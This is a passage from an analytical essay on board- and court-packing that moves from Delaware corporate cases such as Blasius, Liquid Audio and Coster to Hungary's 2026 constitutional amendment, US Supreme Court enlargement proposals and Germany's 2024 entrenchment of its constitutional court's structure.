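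Later research disputes the cost of staggered boards to shareholders. *Board Classification and Managerial Entrenchment* (Bates, Becher and Lemmon, 2008) found that, among companies from 1990 to 2002, a staggered board did not affect whether a company that received a bid was eventually sold. It made a bid less likely, but the effect on the company's value was small. *Staggered Boards and Long-Term Firm Value, Revisited* (Cremers, Litov and Sepe, 2017) followed companies as they adopted or dropped staggered boards and found no evidence that these boards lowered a company's value, and some evidence that they helped companies engaged in innovation.

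These studies don't directly replicate one another, because the 2002 figures cover only hostile bids and separate effective staggered boards from weaker ones. The studies are also dated, since most of the largest American companies have now dropped staggered boards under pressure from shareholders. Neither limitation casts doubt on the mechanism, which is that a challenger who can't add seats, remove directors or shorten terms has to win two elections to take control of the board.

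### Two added seats at Atlas

Atlas, a mining company, had a staggered board of seven directors, and its charter allowed up to fifteen. In 1987 Blasius Industries bought 9.1 percent of Atlas's shares and proposed that Atlas sell assets, borrow heavily and pay the proceeds to shareholders. On December 30 Blasius began collecting written consents, which work like a vote without a meeting, to enlarge the board to fifteen and elect eight Blasius nominees. Those eight would have been a majority, so the staggered terms would not have delayed Blasius in taking control of the board.

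The next day Atlas's directors held an emergency meeting by telephone, enlarged the board to nine and appointed two new members.

| | Directors in office | Seats left under the maximum | Blasius's margin if it filled them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 30 | 7 | 8 | +1 |
| December 31 | 9 | 6 | −3 |

Each of the two appointments took a seat from Blasius and gave it to the other side, so together they moved the margin by four seats. Seitz (2023) later pointed out in *Coster v. UIP Companies, Inc.* that Blasius would then have had to win two elections.

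The directors said they were carrying out an older plan to strengthen the board. In *Blasius Industries, Inc. v. Atlas Corporation*, Allen (1988) did not believe this was their main reason. The chief executive had first approached one of the two appointees in 1986 but had done nothing more until Blasius presented its plan. A regular board meeting was only a week away, and the company's lawyer had wanted to act sooner in case a judge froze the board's size.

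William Allen, who headed the Court of Chancery, nevertheless accepted that the directors had acted in good faith. Both appointees were well qualified. The directors reasonably feared that Blasius's plan would badly damage the company, and Allen was inclined to think the plan was unsound too.

Allen still cancelled the appointments. Courts usually defer to directors' honest decisions about the business, because shareholders have delegated those decisions to them. But the directors' power depends on shareholders being able to replace them, and directors, as the shareholders' agents, can't have the final say on how much power shareholders keep. Atlas's directors could have spent company money persuading shareholders to reject the plan, and they had time to do it.

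Blasius wanted an absolute ban on actions taken mainly to thwart a shareholder vote. Allen refused because he could imagine an exception, such as issuing new shares to stop a buyer from forcing small shareholders to accept a poor price. He required a "compelling justification", and held that directors could not meet that standard merely because they knew better than shareholders did about who should run the company.

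Both sides had tried to pack the board, but Blasius needed the consent of a majority of the shares, while the directors had acted without consulting anyone. Blasius fell short by about 1.5 percent of the shares. Allen also upheld that count, so the old board kept control.

### Moving the meeting, diluting a minority and shortening terms

Allen built on *Schnell v. Chris-Craft* (1971), in which directors facing a difficult election moved the annual meeting to an earlier date and a more remote place, arguing that the statute and bylaws permitted both changes. The Delaware Supreme Court restored the original date, holding that "inequitable action does not become permissible simply because it is legally possible." *Coster v. UIP* (2024), a comment in the Vanderbilt Law Review, describes directors' actions as "twice-tested", first for legality and then for fairness.

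In *Liquid Audio* the Supreme Court extended this protection to a challenger that stood to win only a minority of the seats. Liquid Audio, a digital music company, had five directors on a staggered board. By August 2002 it was clear that MM Companies, which had been trying to take over the company, would win the two seats up for election. The directors then enlarged the board to seven and filled the new seats themselves. MM won the two seats in September, but shareholders rejected its separate proposal to add four more.

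With two of five seats, MM would have been one resignation away from a tie and two away from control, but with two of seven it would have needed three resignations for a tie and four for control. Liquid Audio's directors admitted that they had expected resignations and wanted to prevent either result. The Court of Chancery upheld the expansion because shareholders had the same candidates to choose from as before. The Supreme Court reversed in January 2003. Holland reasoned that shareholders must be able to vote effectively, and that the directors had acted mainly to reduce the effect of an election they were about to lose.

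The directors of Airgas, a supplier of industrial gases, won a dispute over a bylaw that would have shortened some of their terms. In September 2010, Air Products, a rival that wanted to buy the company, won three of the nine seats on Airgas's staggered board. At the same meeting, shareholders passed the bylaw, which moved the next annual meeting to January 2011, four months later. This would have cut about eight months from the terms of three more directors and given Air Products a chance to win a majority.

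The Delaware Supreme Court struck down the bylaw that November. Airgas's charter gave directors three-year terms, and removing a director early required the votes of 67 percent of the shares. The bylaw had much less support, so the court treated it as an unlawful way of removing directors. Unlike *Blasius*, the ruling depended on the charter's wording rather than anyone's motives. It kept the staggered board effective, and Air Products gave up in February 2011 after another court defeat.

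### The present test

By 2023 Allen's standard had become hard to use. The full opinion from Delaware Courts in *Coster v. UIP* recounts how demanding a compelling justification had almost always decided the case against the board, so judges avoided applying the standard to actions they thought reasonable. Chief Justice Collins Seitz combined it with *Schnell* and with the test for defences against takeovers. Together with *Kellner*, the ruling leaves judges with four steps:

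1. They check that the change complies with the statute, the charter and the bylaws. They presume that a bylaw is valid, and the challenger has to prove otherwise.
2. They ask whether the directors interfered with an election of directors or with a shareholder vote in a contest for control. If so, the directors must justify what they did.
3. They ask whether the directors faced a real threat to an important company interest and acted for proper reasons. A pretext fails, and so does the belief that directors know best.
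4. They ask whether the response was reasonable and went no further than the threat required. It may not deprive shareholders of a vote or pressure them into voting a particular way.

The board of UIP, a property company, passed this test. UIP's two equal owners, Marion Coster and Steven Schwat, could not agree on directors, so the existing ones stayed in office. Coster asked a court to appoint a custodian with broad powers to run the company. The directors responded by selling new shares to Peter Bonnell, a long-serving executive, which changed who chose the board without changing the board itself. Coster, Schwat and Bonnell then each owned a third, and Coster could no longer block an election.

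Seitz upheld the sale because a custodian's appointment would have let UIP's partners end contracts it depended on, the company had been promising Bonnell shares for years, and Coster could still outvote Schwat if Bonnell sided with her. The ruling was generous to the directors, since Bonnell was one of only three and the trial court had found that they also wanted to weaken Coster's position. But that court had called the circumstances exceptional, so the case does little to protect an ordinary board that wants to add new voting shareholders.

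In *Kellner*, the directors of AIM ImmunoTech, a drug company, had rewritten the rules for nominating rival candidates, including one rule that was a single sentence of 1,099 words. The Supreme Court found most of the rules valid on their face but unenforceable because the directors had adopted them to defeat the challenger, according to Hunton's *Delaware Supreme Court Rules on Closely Watched Challenge to Advance Notice Bylaws*. The court still granted the challenger no relief, because he and his nominees had given misleading answers, and it declared the case closed, according to Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Clarifies Standards Applicable To Advance Notice Bylaws* (2024).

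The test also applies to removing seats. *Vejseli v. Duffy* (David, 2025) concerned Ionic Digital, a cryptocurrency-mining company about to hold its first election of directors. In February 2025 its directors cut the board from six seats to five, which left one seat up for election instead of two. They announced the meeting without mentioning the cut, and one of the company's lawyers joked in a text message that the challengers would "go nuts" when they found out.

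Ionic's directors said they wanted to save money and to avoid tied votes by having an odd number of seats. But two of the six seats had been vacant, and one of the remaining five still was, so four directors would vote either way. One director testified that the board had worried about recruiting a good candidate during the dispute. David answered that the choice belonged to the shareholders, and reopened nominations for ten days so they could fill both seats. The challengers had to nominate their candidates again because they had failed to disclose an agreement with their backers.

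The main gap in this protection is that directors who plan far enough ahead can make changes they could not defend once a challenger appears. Courts usually defer to directors who change the board on what judges call a "clear day", with no contest in sight. In *Openwave* (2007), a court let directors cut empty seats nearly two months before a contest began. Shareholders may also be unable to challenge a rule early. In April 2025 the Court of Chancery held in *Siegel v. Morse* that a claim against nomination rules was premature without an actual contest, according to Boies Schiller Flexner's *Are the Tides Turning in Delaware for Activist Shareholders*.

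### What public law could borrow

The most useful idea is that incumbents should have to justify changing a vote that could remove them. This fits election boards well. When North Carolina's legislature moved its elections board to the state auditor, the state's judges argued about which executive officer should control the board. A judge using the Delaware approach would also require legislators to explain, with evidence, why they had changed who runs their own elections.

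Delaware judges look for that evidence in what people wrote at the time, and they check whether the remedy fits the stated problem. Utah's enlargement of its supreme court would fare poorly under this test because the court's chief justice had reported almost no backlog. The Court of Justice of the European Union already reasons partly this way about retirement ages.

Public law could also borrow Delaware's view of who is harmed when a board changes size. Ekiner and Felger explain in *Claims Challenging Resolution Reducing Number of Board Seats on Eve of Proxy* that, in an earlier ruling in the Ionic case, the court held that shareholders could sue in their own right because the directors had impaired their voting power. By the same reasoning, a voter or a minority party might challenge an enlargement that weakened an existing right to vote or appoint members.

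How quickly a court rules also matters. The Ionic shareholders had a judgment less than twelve weeks after suing, and the company had postponed its election until after the ruling. András Baka did not get his judgment until a year after his term had ended.

But a legislature can argue that it resembles Atlas's shareholders more than Atlas's directors, because voters elected it and it is changing a body it created. Allen would have let Atlas's shareholders add eight seats if a majority had agreed. Delaware law protects directors against their own shareholders mainly where the company's charter does, as at Airgas. The principle that shareholders should control their directors can't justify protecting an independent public board, which exists partly to resist the current majority.

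Shareholders can also usually sell their shares. Allen described selling and voting as their two general protections against poor management, and heavy selling puts pressure on directors by lowering the share price. Citizens have no shares in an election commission to sell, which is a reason to protect their votes at least as strongly as shareholders' votes. David applied the full test at Ionic, where restrictions prevented shareholders from selling.

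The larger difference is that a company's directors do not control the court that judges them. Atlas's board could not appoint Allen or take away his jurisdiction, whereas Hungary's government chose new constitutional judges and restricted what the court could review. Delaware's legislature can also overrule its courts. In February 2024 the Court of Chancery struck down parts of a contract that gave the founder of Moelis & Company, an investment bank, a veto over many board decisions. By August the legislature had changed the statute to allow such contracts, which may now include promises about the board's size. But Delaware's legislators were not parties to that dispute, unlike a legislature that packs a public board and then overrules the court's decision about it.

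## Is packing ever justified, including to repair a packed body?

Delaware judges can cancel a company's added board seats within weeks. A legislature that packs a public body may face no effective challenge until its majority loses an election, and by then its appointees can have years left to serve. The next majority must either work with them or use its predecessor's methods to replace them. Hungary's new government replaced several of its predecessor's appointees in 2026, and some Democrats want a future American government to add enough seats to the Supreme Court for new justices to outvote its conservative majority.

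### The argument for repair

People who defend such measures usually argue that restructuring the body serves the purpose of its rules better than obeying them would. The rules on terms and appointments exist to stop any one party from controlling the body, but defenders say that a party has taken control by unfair means and the rules now protect that control. They add that if the new government waited for vacancies, the old party's appointees could frustrate it for most of its time in office.

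A claim that a court has been captured is hard to rely on because governments that pack courts routinely make one. Law and Justice, for example, said it was removing communist-era judges from Poland's courts. As Daly (2022) notes in *“Good” Court-Packing?*, would-be autocrats also present their measures as democratic reforms, so a reformer's good faith can't settle whether packing is justified. Szente's criteria for judging bias on Hungary's Constitutional Court would help, but a government should not apply them to its opponents' appointees itself.

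Fixed terms can protect partisans, but they also protect independent members from the pressure towards "prior compliance" that the EU's Court of Justice described in Jóri's case. Daly cites research by the political scientist Gretchen Helmke on Argentina, where Supreme Court judges learned from repeated purges to defer to the government until it looked weak and then rule against it to win favour with its likely successor.

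The claim about delay is easier to check because the end dates of terms are public. The conclusion is the weakest part of the argument, because removing a party's appointees does not restore a body's independence if the new majority alone chooses all the replacements.

Packing may also be a mistake because opponents may retaliate. Thomas Keck, a political scientist, answers that politicians who packed a court cannot credibly appeal to judicial independence when their successors undo it. That answers the packers' complaint, but voters and litigants who had no part in the packing also rely on the norm against it. The legal scholar Oren Tamir suggests that reformers openly admit to breaking the norm while insisting that it matters. But such an admission is easy to make, and a later government can make the same one.

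### Daly's five questions

Daly proposes examining the condition and direction of the country's democracy, the reformers' stated purpose, the other reforms available, how open the process is, and the risk that later governments will repeat the move. The best fit is Argentina after its military dictatorship collapsed in 1983.

The context in Argentina favoured a purge. The junta had dismissed the whole Supreme Court in 1976 and appointed judges who were unlikely to challenge it. The new president, Raúl Alfonsín, wanted a court without ties to the dictatorship, but his government never fully explained to the public why this purge was exceptional. He had few alternatives, because prosecuting the junta's leaders was using up the political support he would have needed for a new constitution, but he could have impeached the judges. They resigned after his plan to remove them by decree became public.

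The replacements had considerable support from both main parties and no connection to the executive. They struck down a ban on remarriage after divorce, and during an economic crisis they refused to let the government cut pensions without Congress's approval.

It happened again in 1990, when President Carlos Menem added four seats to Argentina's Supreme Court, asking why he should be the only president in fifty years without "his own court". The enlarged court reversed many of the previous court's rulings on rights, and in a case against the central bank it replaced a finished judgment in its register with one that suited the government better. From 2003 President Néstor Kirchner had allies in Congress impeach Menem's appointees. His reforms also cut the court from nine seats to five, which left him with two fewer appointments.

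Daly concludes that Alfonsín had a good reason for the purge, but that his informal method made Menem's packing easier. The second conclusion is doubtful, because Argentina's rulers had already purged the court five times between 1946 and 1976, and Daly concedes that Menem might have packed it whatever Alfonsín had done.

Critics of the framework have mostly objected to its demands on process. Tamir and the legal scholars Joshua Braver and Aslı Bâli argue that a fully open process may be impossible in a divided country, and Daly agrees that insisting on one could waste a brief chance for reform. Bâli also objected to sorting cases into "good" and "bad" packing, and Daly now prefers "better" and "worse". The five questions help compare proposals, but they have no agreed weights, so two people can give the same five answers and still disagree about the result.

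### Does packing always go with democratic decline?

*Court-packing and democratic decay* (Garcia Holgado and Sánchez Urribarri, 2023) argues that packing a court does not necessarily lead to democratic decay. It compares Argentina under Menem with Venezuela under Hugo Chávez and Nicolás Maduro, using interviews, court rulings, newspapers and memoirs. It defines packing narrowly, as adding judges to create a new majority for political purposes, which excludes cases where a government only removes judges.

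Menem's packing was "policy-driven" because he wanted quick approval for market reforms. Packing under Chávez and Maduro was "regime-driven" because they wanted judges who would help them replace the democratic system. Both kinds harmed judicial independence, but Argentina remained a democracy. Venezuela was already close to autocracy when Maduro took office in 2013, and further packing in 2015 helped complete the change.

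One counterexample shows that packing does not always destroy democracy, but two contrasting cases can't show how often it does. Motives are also hard to identify when someone must decide whether to support a packing bill, because part of the evidence is how the new judges later behave. And a country can stay democratic while its court gets much worse. Daly describes Menem's court as an "engine of democratic decay", which is compatible with Argentina's elections remaining free.

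Turkey's enlargement of its Constitutional Court looks better judged in 2014 than after 2016. The 2010 referendum that enlarged the judicial council also expanded the court from eleven permanent judges and four alternates to seventeen permanent judges, and let individuals complain to it directly. By July 2014 the court had found violations of individual rights in 165 judgments and had overturned a blanket ban on Twitter. After the failed coup of 2016, the government purged some 4,000 judges, and the court approved the removal of two of its own members. Daly blames Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's wider accumulation of power more than the enlargement.

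In *Between Ideology, Strategy, and Polarization*, Aydin-Cakir tries to separate the two causes by analysing how each judge voted on each legal provision in 8,147 cases that the Turkish court decided between 2002 and 2024. Packing could change votes by bringing in partisans, showing the other judges how strong the government was, or dividing the court. Aydin-Cakir found that judges' ideology mattered, but that political pressure and divisions within the court affected how far they acted on it.

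That is better evidence than a count of wins and losses before and after a reform. But Erdoğan's power grew during the same years in which he reshaped the court, so we can't observe the effect of either change alone. The study also measures votes, not the health of Turkish democracy. Comparisons between countries have a similar problem, because leaders who are already dismantling democracy have the most reason to pack courts. Packing therefore looks more harmful on average than it would be under a government that respected other limits.

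### Hungary's 17th Amendment

Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 141 of the 199 seats in Hungary's parliament on April 12, 2026, which let it amend the constitution alone. Fidesz nominees held all fifteen seats on the Constitutional Court. President Tamás Sulyok, a former head of that court whom the Fidesz majority elected in 2024, could stay in office until 2029. Magyar had promised before the election to dismiss Orbán's appointees, according to ICTJ's *Hungary’s Parliament Votes to Remove Orban-Appointed President from Office* (2026), but Sulyok refused to resign.

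Parliament passed the 17th Amendment on July 13 by 139 votes to 6, with Fidesz boycotting the vote (Šaravanja (2026), in *Mađarski parlament potvrdio suca Ustavnog suda, Fidesz najavio nove pravne bitke*). The amendment ended the president's term the day after it took effect and restored an age limit of 70 for constitutional judges, which removed four of them on September 1, including the court's president, Péter Polt. IntelliNews' *Hungarian MPs push through constitutional amendment removing President Tamas Sulyok* describes Polt as a former Fidesz member of parliament whom many accuse of obstructing investigations as chief prosecutor.

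Other parts of the amendment undid Fidesz's changes without removing anyone. Judges will again elect their own president, and the court can again review budget and tax laws. Judges' terms go back from twelve years to nine.

The government called the amendment a constitutional "reset" and said it could not wait for the slower, more inclusive process of writing a new constitution. It was urgent partly because the EU had frozen funds over rule-of-law concerns and some were about to expire. The government also had reason to act while it held two-thirds of the seats, since about 35 policy areas are covered by cardinal laws, which need a two-thirds vote to change, according to *Nowelizacja Konstytucji Węgier* (2026), an analysis by the Polish research institute OSW.

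Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) accepted that the government had a mandate to reverse Fidesz's "arbitrary stacking" of institutions, but objected that it gave the public five days to comment, changed the constitution to remove Sulyok instead of impeaching him, and set an age limit resembling the one Fidesz used against judges in 2011. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Opinion on the Draft Seventeenth Amendment to the Fundamental Law of Hungary* (2026) noted that even an ordinary bill needs at least eight days of consultation. The committee accepted the age limit and thought that Sulyok's failures in office could justify removing him if the government set out its reasons in detail. Fidesz told a Venice Commission delegation in October that the amendment broke European rule-of-law standards, according to Gondola's *A Velencei Bizottság vizsgálja a Tisza-kormány joggyakorlatát* (2026).

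Some scholars defended the removals. *The New Constitutional Amendment and the Removal of the President* (2026), an article on the legal site Verfassungsblog, argued that Sulyok's apparent partiality justified an exceptional, temporary measure, since his successor will serve only until a new constitution takes effect, or for five years at most. *Magyar's Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the Roots* (Jaraczewski, 2026) called the dismissals dangerous but necessary.

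Wojciech Sadurski, who has documented how Fidesz and Law and Justice captured courts, is more guarded. In *Magyar's Constitutional Moment* (2026), he cites the view that Magyar can credibly claim a mandate to undo Orbán's whole project. But Tisza won 70 percent of the seats with 54 percent of the vote, almost exactly Fidesz's result in 2022. Fidesz's two-thirds majority was too inflated to justify its changes, so a similar majority cannot by itself justify Tisza's. The defence has to depend on what Fidesz did to the institutions and on what the amendment restores.

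### Were there other ways?

The Constitutional Court would have conducted any impeachment, so Fidesz's nominees would have judged a man who used to lead their court. The government had good reason to doubt the outcome, but it never attempted impeachment. An unreasonable acquittal would have been strong evidence that the ordinary route was unavailable.

The argument from EU money is weaker. ConstitutionNet's *Out of Illiberal Christian Democracy* notes that Hungary could arguably meet the EU's conditions with ordinary laws, which needed President Sulyok's signature. Removing him was urgent only if he would have refused. On July 19 he signed the amendment that dismissed him, a day after condemning it in a video. He may have signed because refusing would have led to impeachment, but the same threat could have made him sign an anti-corruption bill.

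The age limit is harder to assess. The amendment restored the limit that Fidesz had abolished in 2013, but applied it to judges already on the court. Terms had lasted twelve years, so none of the four can have joined while the old limit was in force. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected Poland's lower retirement age even though many of the Polish judges had joined under the same limit. Hungary could have applied the limit only to new judges, as Britain did in 1959, or phased it in. Either would have left Polt in charge of the court for longer, and the government wanted to end his tenure quickly.

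The court obstructed the government less than the government had feared. Sulyok asked it in June to interpret the constitution, but seven of the fifteen judges withdrew, citing conflicts of interest. That left eight when the court needed ten, Daily News Hungary reported. In August the court rejected challenges to the 17th Amendment and to an earlier amendment that bars Orbán from becoming prime minister again. According to Verfassungsblog's *Constitutional Politics in Action* (2026), the judges held that the petitioners were really asking them to review the amendments' content, which they may not do. Fidesz had written that restriction into the constitution in 2013. The judges may have been more independent than their critics believed, or they may have been deferring to a government that could remove them, as Helmke's Argentine judges did.

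Tisza then filled the empty seats quickly. On July 27 parliament elected Pál Sonnevend to replace Csaba Hende, whose term had lapsed under the amendment. HRT's *Magyarova Tisza u "žurbi" imenovala novog suca ustavnog suda* (2026) reports that the election was so fast that critics compared it to Orbán's methods. On September 15 parliament elected five more judges by 137 votes to 6 (ma.hu's *Megválasztották az Alkotmánybíróság új tagjait* (2026)). The five include a professor of constitutional law, two senior judges and the legal director of Transparency International's Hungarian branch.

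Tisza's nominees therefore held six of the fifteen seats, which moved its margin from −15 to −3. By Fidesz's count, the amendment cut short the terms of five judges. Without those departures, Tisza would have had one seat to fill. The new judges have good credentials, but Tisza nominated all six and had enough votes to elect them on its own.

No outside body had ruled on any of this by early December. Sulyok had asked the Venice Commission for its opinion almost half a year earlier. The commission first planned an urgent procedure, then postponed the matter to October. After the Hungarian government added questions about the new constitution, the commission expected to adopt an opinion at its December 11–12 session (Sereg, 2026, *Egyre több a kérdőjel Sulyok Tamás ügyében, a kormány lépése is bekavart*).

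### Thirteen justices

Some Americans want to add four seats to the Supreme Court, for a total of thirteen. Republican presidents appointed six of the nine justices, so four Democratic appointees would turn a 3–6 minority into a 7–6 majority. A 2021 bill to add the seats did not pass, and any such bill would need a sympathetic president.

Supporters of enlarging the US Supreme Court say that Republicans captured it. In 2016 the Republican Senate refused to consider Merrick Garland, Barack Obama's nominee, because it was an election year. In 2020 it confirmed Amy Coney Barrett 52 to 48, eight days before the election. Republican presidents also appointed fourteen of the eighteen justices who joined between 1969 and 2018. The political theorist Jan-Werner Müller argued in 2020 that Democrats had to "fight fire with fire", and wanted enlargement to accompany stronger voting rights and statehood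 for Puerto Rico and Washington, DC. Some supporters also argue that the Court should have one justice for each of the thirteen federal courts of appeals, although justices no longer travel to the circuits to hold trials.

Opponents reply that Republicans filled real vacancies by the usual procedure, however cynically. Braver adds that the enlargements before the Civil War are poor precedents because Congress made them in a very different institutional setting. A commission that Joe Biden set up reported in December 2021 that its members profoundly disagreed about enlargement, but that eighteen-year terms had significant support in both parties. Fixed terms would reduce the importance of any one vacancy, but they would take decades to change the Court fully and might need a constitutional amendment. Adding seats is the fastest way to change the majority, though fixed terms are better for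 making the Court less partisan.

Retaliation is the main problem, and it would take fewer new seats than the original move. Democrats would need four new seats to gain a majority of one. Republicans, then holding six of thirteen, would need only two more to retake the majority (8 of 15), and Democrats would then need another two (9 of 17). The legal scholar Mark Tushnet thinks a stable outcome is possible if Democrats stay in power long enough to protect voting rights and end gerrymandering. That could happen, but Republicans would have no reason to accept a plan that is safe only if Democrats keep winning.

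### Telling repair from capture

Five conditions would make a claim of repair more credible.

| Condition | Hungary, 2026 | Thirteen US justices |
|---|---|---|
| People outside the government had already documented the capture | Yes | Disputed |
| Ordinary remedies had failed or clearly would | Partly; nobody tried impeachment | Partly; term limits would be slow |
| The change restores earlier rules | Mostly | No; the Court has had nine seats since 1869 |
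| Anyone removed gets reasons and a hearing | No hearing | Nobody loses a seat |
| The governing party does not choose the new members alone | No | No |

The claim that the court was captured is much stronger in Hungary than in the United States. Szente and the three Hungarian rights groups had documented Fidesz's takeover of the court years before Tisza came to power, while Republicans in the United States exploited vacancies without changing the Court's size. But the American plan would cut no one's term short, whereas Hungary's amendment left the people it removed, like András Baka after 2012, with no national court able to review their dismissal. Old rules can be restored without removing judges, as Israel's repeal bill would do by bringing back the old selection committee.

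Both cases fail the most important condition, which determines whether a body becomes independent or just comes under another party's control. Tisza could have met it in July while giving up little by reviving the pre-2010 nominating committee, with one member from each party, which would have given the opposition a say in the first replacements. An American plan could meet it by dividing the new seats equally between the parties' nominees, but adding two from each party would leave the conservatives ahead by eight to five. Most supporters of enlargement would see no point in that, since they want to change the majority.

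## How can the size and selection rules of a body be made hard to change?

Legislators who care about a body's independence have a reason to protect its composition rules before anyone packs it. An ordinary statute usually can't do this, because a later legislature can repeal it. British and American lawyers treat it as a basic principle that one legislature may not bind the next. In 1879 the US Supreme Court applied the principle to an Ohio law that had "permanently established" the town of Canfield as a county seat, and held that the promise did not bind later legislatures.

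### A challenge to the principle

Posner and Vermeule (2002), in *Legislative Entrenchment*, argue that American law should abandon the principle that one legislature cannot bind its successors. They imagine a law that bans bicycles in a park and requires a two-thirds vote to lift the ban. A later simple majority could repeal the two-thirds requirement and then the ban. The original legislature can prevent this by also requiring a two-thirds vote to repeal the requirement.

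The usual objection to letting a legislature bind its successors is that every legislature has equal authority. Posner and Vermeule answer that a rule letting every legislature do this also treats them equally. They add that nobody objects to sunset clauses, which make a law expire on a set date and so also shape the law a later legislature inherits.

The law professors John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport, quoted in Point of Order's *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part II)* (2013), defend the principle. They argue that a law later legislatures can't repeal works like part of the constitution, and that the US Constitution allows additions only through its own amendment procedure.

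Critics of Posner and Vermeule have the better argument about packing. If Posner and Vermeule were right, a bare majority could add four seats to a court and, in the same bill, require a two-thirds vote to remove them, so undoing the change would take more votes than making it. Posner and Vermeule also take no position on whether courts should enforce such a law, and without enforcement a later majority could ignore it with little consequence.

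### Germany's 2024 amendment

The more reliable method is to put the rules in a constitution, as Germany did for its Federal Constitutional Court in December 2024. The court hears cases in two panels of eight judges, called senates. Before the amendment, the constitution, known as the Basic Law, required each chamber of parliament to elect half the judges, but left the number of judges and the length of their terms to an ordinary statute.

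In 2019 the legal writer Maximilian Steinbeis described how a fictional chancellor could add a third senate to Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, fill it with allies and send it all the cases against the government. Hamenstädt explains in *Strengthening the Resilience of the German Federal Constitutional Court* that this scenario and events in Poland led to calls for better protection. The court itself supported the change and pointed out that autocrats elsewhere had targeted constitutional courts (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2024).

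The amendment needed 489 votes in the Bundestag, the directly elected chamber, and passed by 600 to 69. The Bundesrat, which represents the state governments, approved it the next day. The table draws on the text and explanatory notes in the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Grundgesetzes (Artikel 93 und 94)* (2024).

| Rule | Where it is now |
|---|---|
| Two senates of eight judges | Basic Law |
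| Each chamber elects half of each senate | Basic Law |
| Twelve-year terms, an age limit of 68 and no re-election | Basic Law |
| Judges stay after their terms until a successor arrives | Basic Law |
| The court writes its own rules of procedure | Basic Law |
| Two-thirds vote to elect a judge | Ordinary law |
| If one chamber can't agree, the other may elect the judge | Ordinary law, with the Basic Law's permission |
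| Which senate hears which cases | Ordinary law |

A simple majority can no longer add judges, cut seats or lower the retirement age, so it could not copy what Hungary did in 2011 or Poland in 2018. Judges also stay until a successor arrives, which makes it harder to empty the court by refusing to fill seats, as Václav Klaus did in the Czech Republic.

The main gap is the two-thirds vote for electing judges. A party with a simple majority in the Bundestag could abolish that requirement and then fill the Bundestag's half of the court alone, but only as vacancies arose. The Bundestag elects eight of the sixteen judges for twelve-year terms, so an average four-year parliament would fill two or three seats, plus any that fell vacant early. The party's allies could never hold more than four of the eight seats in either senate. But a tied senate can't declare a law unconstitutional, so four reliable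 allies would be enough to protect the government's own laws.

The other gap is case allocation. A majority can't create Steinbeis's third senate, but it could still pass a statute sending politically sensitive cases to whichever of the two senates it finds friendlier.

### Supermajorities and a second body's consent

A supermajority rule stops a bare majority from making any change the rule covers. It is weakest when it exists only in a chamber's own procedures. For example, the US Senate's sixty-vote rule helps protect the size of the Supreme Court, but a majority of senators could set it aside.

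Germany had a reason to keep its two-thirds vote for judges in an ordinary statute rather than the Basic Law. A supermajority requirement lets a minority leave seats unfilled, and Hamenstädt points out that such a blockade would be very hard to end if the requirement were in the constitution. A simple majority can end the blockade by amending the statute, but it can then also install its own candidates. Another bill before the Bundestag would have put the two-thirds vote in the Basic Law.

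Parliament instead chose a fallback for electing constitutional court judges, set out in the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Bundesverfassungsgerichtsgesetzes und des Untersuchungsausschussgesetzes* (2024). If the responsible chamber has not elected a judge within three months of receiving the court's own nominations, the other chamber may do so, still by a two-thirds majority. This works against a party that can block appointments in one chamber but not in both.

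If changing a body's rules requires a second body's consent, an attacker must control both. An early German draft, the Niedersächsisches Justizministerium's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Grundgesetzes (Artikel 93 und 94)*, would have required the Bundesrat's consent to federal laws giving the Federal Constitutional Court additional kinds of cases, but the final text has no such clause. A broader version, covering the whole statute on the court, would have been a good answer to the problem of the two-thirds vote. The two chambers could have changed the two-thirds requirement together during a blockade, but the Bundestag could not have abolished it alone.

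Requiring a second body's consent protects little when one party controls both bodies. The Bundesrat is a fairly strong check because Germany's states vote at different times and often have different coalitions. A second chamber elected on the same day and in the same way as the first would be a much weaker check.

*How to avoid constitutional court-packing in an era of democratic backsliding* (2024) argues against another option, keeping politicians out of the selection of judges altogether, because a court whose rulings bind everyone needs the legitimacy that elected institutions give it. It also argues that a single selection method is unlikely to suit every country.

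### Delay and protection for sitting members

A rule that postpones any change until after the next election makes packing risky, because the other side may win and fill the seats. Under the US Constitution, for example, a change in congressional pay takes effect only after the next House election. Delay can discourage adding seats, cutting seats and changing the selection rules. It does little against a party that is confident of winning, and it can give a government a reason to leave seats empty until the change takes effect, as Israel's 2025 amendment did.

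A legislature can repeal a delay set by ordinary statute, like any other statutory protection, in the same bill that makes the change. Sweden's constitution avoids this by requiring two votes on an amendment, with a general election between them, so voters can remove the majority that proposed it before the second vote.

A standing rule could prevent changes to a body's size, structure or age limit from shortening the terms of sitting members. This would stop most swaps and remove much of the gain from reconstitution, since the old members would move to the new body. It would not stop expansion, which removes nobody. The rule would also protect a government's appointees once it has packed a body.

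### Protecting the amendment rule and enforcing it

Hungary required a four-fifths majority for new constitutions, but lost that rule because a two-thirds majority could repeal it, which illustrates Posner and Vermeule's point about self-protection. Anyone who entrenches a board's size should therefore check that the amendment procedure is at least as hard to change as the rule it protects.

Even a rule that protects itself can be evaded. Posner and Vermeule imagine a legislature that closes the Jane Doe Park, where bicycles are banned, and reopens it as the John Smith Recreational Area, where the ban no longer applies. A government can evade composition rules in the same way by abolishing a body and replacing it with a new one, as Hungary did with its data-protection commissioner. Posner and Vermeule respond to this objection that judges already have to recognise disguised violations in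 every area of law.

Courts that review a law's purpose can cover moves that the drafters of a constitution did not foresee, because a judge can ask whether a merger or an enlargement fits the reason the government gives for it. This depends on having judges whom the government has not yet chosen and who still have the power to hear the case. In 2013, Hungary's parliament took away the constitutional court's power to review the content of constitutional amendments. Review is also easier to defend when the law changes an election commission or a regulator than when it changes the court itself, because the judges are not ruling on their own influence.

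A treaty can give the final decision to judges whom the government does not choose. The EU's Court of Justice could still rule against Hungary's government after Fidesz changed the country's constitution. But a treaty protects only what it covers, and EU law had no rule on the number of judges on a national constitutional court. Judgments can also come too late to restore anyone to office, and a state can leave a treaty.

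Britain's Acts of Union with Scotland (1706) and Ireland (1800) are an older example of why an outside court matters. The Acts contained terms meant to bind later parliaments, but the constitutional lawyer A. V. Dicey wrote that Parliament disregarded some of them in the nineteenth century. Posner and Vermeule still count the Acts as successes because they lasted longer than many constitutions. That is fair as a measure of durability, but neither Scotland nor Ireland had an outside court to turn to when Parliament disregarded the terms.

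### Fixing the US Supreme Court at nine

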